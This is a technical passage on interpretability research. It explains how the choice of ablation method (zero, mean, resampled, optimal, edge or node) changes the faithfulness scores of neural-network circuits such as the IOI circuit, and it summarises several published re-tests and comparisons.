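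In the smallest MambaVision model, ablation and its shuffled version reduced accuracy by almost the same amount. Over 50,000 images and 12 blocks, the average difference in accuracy was −0.016 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. For the block that seemed most important, ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 points and the shuffled version lowered it by 1.29.

In two attention-only image models, the same test did find differences that depended on content, in 7 of 12 layers of DeiT-Small and 8 of 12 blocks of Swin-T, and they went in both directions. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, mean ablation caused a drop of 1.4 points and the shuffled vector a drop of 10.1, so the mean did much less damage than an arbitrary change of the same size. MambaVision's single-block effects are also small, which leaves little room for a difference. The content-dependent share of its total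 damage was similar to Swin-T's.

Kousar and Zia then replaced each block's output with its real output on another image. If the damage came from the mean being unrealistic, this should have done less damage than mean ablation. In this model, it never did significantly less, and for seven of the 12 blocks it did significantly more, as expected from its larger displacement of the output. The ranking of the blocks barely changed (correlation 0.96).

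The choice of reference images did matter. When Kousar and Zia ran the model on larger images and recomputed the means at that size, mean ablation did 0.23 points more damage than the shuffled vector. The difference disappeared when they used means from the original size, because the size mismatch added the same kind of disturbance to both.

Ablating blocks in groups also revealed content that the single-block tests missed. Removing all six attention blocks lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Shuffled vectors in the same six places lowered it by at most 7.8 points, even when Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle throughout each stage of the network so that the vectors still reinforced one another.

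## Does the choice of ablation change the verdict on a circuit?

The choice of ablation can change the verdict on a circuit, sometimes by enough to make a good circuit look bad. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies that tested parts of transformers by overwriting activations, and no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in whether they ablated whole components or single connections, what they replaced the activations with, and which token positions they changed. Miller and colleagues then varied these choices on circuits published by other researchers.

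### Re-testing the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference when they replaced the outputs of the heads outside the circuit with their means over p_ABC. A score above 100% is also a failure of faithfulness, because the circuit's logit difference in favor of the correct name is then larger than the model's.

When Miller and colleagues replaced the means with activations from individual p_ABC prompts, the scores fell. The drop was statistically significant for node ablation (p = 0.00001) but not for edge ablation. The scores also fell when they ignored the circuit's token positions and counted each head as inside or outside the circuit at every position.

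Edge ablation moved the scores the other way. It changes a component's output only for one chosen downstream component, so an experimenter can cut every connection that the circuit diagram leaves out. When the ablation respected the diagram's token positions, the median score was well over 100%. This setting best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the model, so the result is more worrying than the others. Edge ablation cuts everything that node ablation cuts, plus the unlisted connections between heads inside the circuit. Since cutting those connections raises the score, they must on balance have been reducing the model's preference for the correct name.

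The score also depended on the number of prompts in the mean. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template, and Miller and colleagues found that the score kept rising as they added more. Resampling can be seen as taking a "mean" over one prompt. An average over n independent prompts has sampling noise with variance E‖δ‖²/n, where δ is a single prompt's deviation from the true mean on p_ABC. With seven prompts, a head that outputs names still passes on seven particular names, each at a seventh of its usual strength. A larger sample makes each name weaker still. This probably explains why resampling scored lowest and large samples highest, and it means the 87% partly reflects the sample size.

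The score also depends on how it is averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, while the circuit's are 3 and 3. Both average 3, so the circuit scores 100%. But the percentages for the individual prompts are 300% and 60%, which average 180%. Averaging the per-prompt percentages also gave a substantially higher score on the real circuit.

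Neither number is a good summary. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which happens when the full model barely prefers either name and the denominator is close to zero, and such prompts can dominate an average of percentages. The original formula avoids that problem but doesn't show how badly the circuit fits individual prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and the circuit did consistently better with the two names in one order than in the other.

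A second circuit, from a four-layer, attention-only model that fills in argument names in the documentation of Python functions, was similarly sensitive. Miller and colleagues found that it did much better under edge ablation with means than with resampled activations. Restricting the circuit to its stated token positions also had a large effect, and the low scores suggest that important computation happens at positions the circuit leaves out.

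### When resampling supplies a wrong answer

The results of mean and resample ablation differed most for a circuit in the language model Pythia-2.8B for recalling which sport an athlete plays. The prompt names a player, and the model has to choose between football, baseball and basketball. Miller and colleagues ablated every edge outside the circuit. The circuit's accuracy was 0% with resampled activations, much lower than with mean activations.

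Random guessing would give 33%, so missing information alone can't explain the 0%. Each replacement came from a prompt about a player of a different sport, so the ablated parts pushed the model toward a specific wrong answer. Ablating the whole model produced the same contrast, with accuracy of about 33% using means and 0% using resampling. Miller and colleagues add that the researchers who found the circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, rather than list everything needed to answer, so the 0% doesn't refute them.

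In a public discussion of these results, a reader asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as a way to approximate resampling with less compute. Joseph Miller replied that resampling takes no more compute, since both methods overwrite activations, and that resampling biases the model towards a particular wrong output. The reader had meant the version of resampling that averages the effects of many replacements, which does take more compute.

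If every replacement favours a wrong sport strongly enough to override the sports circuit, accuracy under resampling stays at 0% even when averaged over a hundred runs. Mean ablation averages the activations across sports before the rest of the model uses them, so the ablated parts carry little information about any one player. It is therefore the better test of whether the circuit contains enough information to answer. Resampling here tests whether the circuit can also outweigh contrary evidence from the rest of the network, which is a harder requirement.

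### How the ablation helps define the task

Miller and colleagues conclude more broadly from these results that a set of prompts has a well-defined best circuit only for a given ablation and metric. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so we already know what the model computes.

The program, X-Proportion, computes at each position the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. One attention head has a direct connection from the input, but it uses only each character's position from that connection.

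The connection gives the head the same position information whatever the characters are. Resampling it from another input therefore changes nothing the head uses, and a circuit can omit the connection without loss. Zero ablation erases the positions and makes the output wrong, so the circuit has to include the connection. The correct circuits under the two ablations therefore differ by one edge, even though the model and inputs are the same.

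Mean ablation can make an edge that carries a positional signal look necessary or unnecessary, depending on how the experimenter computes the mean. If the experimenter averages separately at each position, the mean equals the real signal, so ablation leaves the signal intact and the edge looks unnecessary. If the experimenter averages over all positions, ablation removes the signal and the edge looks necessary.

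This affected a benchmark by Conmy and colleagues, which tested three circuit-finding algorithms on X-Proportion and another compiled model. They took the edges needed under zero ablation as the right answer, but the algorithms searched with resampling or an approximation to it. All three appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the right answer, and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges rather than nodes, all three recovered it perfectly.

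For IOI, the choice of ablation depends on whether the circuit should include the components that predict that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if it should and mean ablation if it need not, although using a mean over general web text would also remove most of the signal that a name comes next. Either circuit can be correct, as long as the researcher states which question they are asking.

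Some of the variation in their re-tests doesn't fit this account. Averaging over a hundred prompts instead of seven estimates the same mean more accurately and leaves the model's task unchanged. If the score moves when the sample grows, it has a measurement error that the researcher should reduce. By contrast, the researcher can choose between a p_ABC mean and a web-text mean only after deciding what the circuit is supposed to explain.

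### Searching for circuits under each ablation

Ablation also guides the algorithms that search for circuits. Li and Janson looked for small sets of edges in GPT-2 small that reproduce the model's predictions on two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than. Greater-Than uses prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", which the model should continue with a number above 12. Their algorithm gives each edge a probability of belonging to the circuit and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. When it used optimal ablation, it learned the replacement constants at the same time.

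On IOI, the best loss for circuits of 1,000 edges was 62% lower under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling. The advantage was larger for smaller circuits. Optimal ablation also had the lowest loss on Greater-Than.

Optimal ablation can't do worse than mean ablation on any given circuit, so only the size of the gap between them is informative. That size implies that much of a small circuit's loss under mean ablation comes from spoofing.

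The change matters for circuits that people found by hand. Li and Janson compared them with the best circuits their search could find:

| Ablation | IOI: searched circuit's loss compared with the hand-found one | Greater-Than: the same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 29% lower | 42% lower |
| Mean, resample or paired counterfactual | 84–85% lower | 70–84% lower |

In the optimal-ablation row, the searched circuits have the same number of edges as the hand-found ones, while in the other row they have fewer. So under the older methods, an algorithm could find a circuit with fewer edges than the hand-found IOI circuit and less than a sixth of its loss. Under optimal ablation, the hand-found circuit was fairly close to the best for its size.

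Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, because the hand-found circuits rest on a detailed understanding of the model and arguably contain its important parts. The argument is reasonable but partly circular, because it uses the circuits to validate the same metric that makes them look good. Fitted constants might also inflate any sensible circuit's score by compensating for what the circuit lacks.

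### Comparisons in newer models

Some conclusions hold when the ablation method changes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* studied circuits for six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Its main experiments zero-ablated each circuit and measured how much accuracy the model lost. It then repeated them with mean ablation, taking the means over altered versions of the task's prompts.

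Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses when the experimenter ablates the circuit than when they ablate a random set of similar parts, as a share of the original accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy the model loses on a task when the experimenter ablates that task's circuit than when they ablate the circuits of other tasks. The study selected circuits with two gradient-based scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

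| Circuit made of | Scoring method | Necessity, zero → mean | Specificity gap, zero → mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 0.56 → 0.59 | 0.7 → 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 0.11 → 0.14 | 5.4 → 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 → 0.49 | 29.4 → 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 → 0.45 | 26.8 → 30.7 |

The main finding holds under both zero and mean ablation. Circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers are barely specific to their task, and circuits made of neurons are much more specific. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.97 for the coarser circuits and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. The results differed most for the RelP neuron circuits in the two Llama models, whose necessity fell from 0.48–0.49 to 0.36–0.39, and for the addition task, which had a larger specificity gap under mean ablation in three models.

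These tests are less demanding of the ablation method than the IOI test was. They remove a small circuit and leave the rest of the model running, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the circuit and removed nearly every other head-position pair. They also compare two ablations of the same kind, so some of the damage from unnatural values cancels out. The study did not repeat the experiments with resampling.

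The answer was less stable in a finer comparison. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models copy rare and common words using different circuits. Each prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, then unrelated tokens, then A B C, and the model should continue with D. They extracted circuits from five Pythia models for tokens in four frequency bands and for a mixed control. The circuits for different bands had noticeably different edges.

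To see whether those differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found for only one band. If the added edges were specialised for that band, they should have raised accuracy more on it than on the others. With resampling, they did so by a small but statistically significant margin in every model, whereas with mean ablation the margin was not significant in any model.

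| Model | Own-band advantage, resampling (percentage points) | Own-band advantage, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 4.8 |

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that resampling probably produces the advantage. The mean-ablation results only weakly support this, because the advantage was larger under mean ablation in the three biggest models and was not significant only because it varied more. In those models, the shared edges alone had an accuracy of at most 0.5% under mean ablation, so there was hardly a working circuit to add to. When the researchers included a fifth band of very rare tokens, the advantage under mean ablation was positive in every model, with a p-value of 0.041 in two of them. The researchers treat those values as exploratory.

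The zero-ablation result looks cleaner, with an advantage of at most 1.2 points in any model, but zeroing most of the edges reduced the three largest models to almost no accuracy. The other tests give stronger evidence against specialised circuits. Even under resampling, edges found for one band helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own.

Mean ablation did more damage than resampling in this study, the reverse of the IOI re-test, probably because the two studies resampled differently. Miller and colleagues drew the replacement names independently of the original prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a paired prompt that differed only in the five repeated tokens at the end, so the replacement activations still carried most of the original context, including the token to copy. A mean over many such prompts removes that context.

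The node-versus-edge effect also reversed. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection from the components in the shared core, rather than only the selected edges, the core's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B rose from 12% to 97%. Connections that a circuit's description omits can therefore raise its score in a node-level test, although in IOI they lowered it.

The choice of ablation can decide whether there is a circuit to report, as a small experiment on Gemma-2-2B shows. A hobbyist trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the model. This second network rewrites the layer's activations as combinations of learned directions called features. One feature responded to repeated words and phrases. Zero-ablating one head cut the feature's activity by 57%, which suggested that the head drove the feature, but mean-ablating the same head raised the activity by 7%.

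The simplest explanation is that the feature depended on the head's constant output rather than on anything the head computed from the prompt. But the mean came from the same test sequences, all of which contained a repetition, so it may have preserved some of the repetition signal, as the p_IOI mean did for the duplicate token heads. Using a mean over sequences without repetition would help distinguish these two explanations. The result covers one layer of one model, and the experimenter didn't try resampling.

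### Circuits that fit by cancellation

An algorithm that searches for circuits may also select one that looks faithful because its ablation errors cancel. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3, and a proposed circuit leaves out two components: A, which adds 2 relative to its mean, and B, which subtracts 2. Mean-ablating both leaves the logit difference at 3, so the circuit looks perfectly faithful even though the model uses both components. With 30 components to keep or ablate, there are over a billion possible circuits, and an optimiser that favours small circuits with the right output will tend to find ones where the errors cancel.

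This concern arose over models designed to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned the models to isolate the circuit responsible for each of several simple tasks, and these circuits often contained neurons that correspond to natural concepts. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates their main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not match the models' "true computations".

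Researchers who work on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts, report similar behaviour when they prune their own graphs. They warn that zero- or mean-ablating many nodes in a large graph can produce almost any desired output with very few nodes left. To address this, they choose the ablations adversarially. They first pick the nodes to keep, then use gradient ascent to find which of the other nodes to ablate, and which to leave running, to make the loss as high as possible. In the example above, this would ablate A and leave B running, and the logit difference would drop from 3 to 1.

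The researchers make the adversary commit to one choice for a whole batch of inputs, because an adversary that could choose separately for each input might exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit. Wang and colleagues' completeness test has a similar purpose, but it removes heads from inside the circuit, while this test varies what happens outside it. The researcher still has to choose and justify the value, such as zero or a mean, that the adversary writes into the nodes it ablates.
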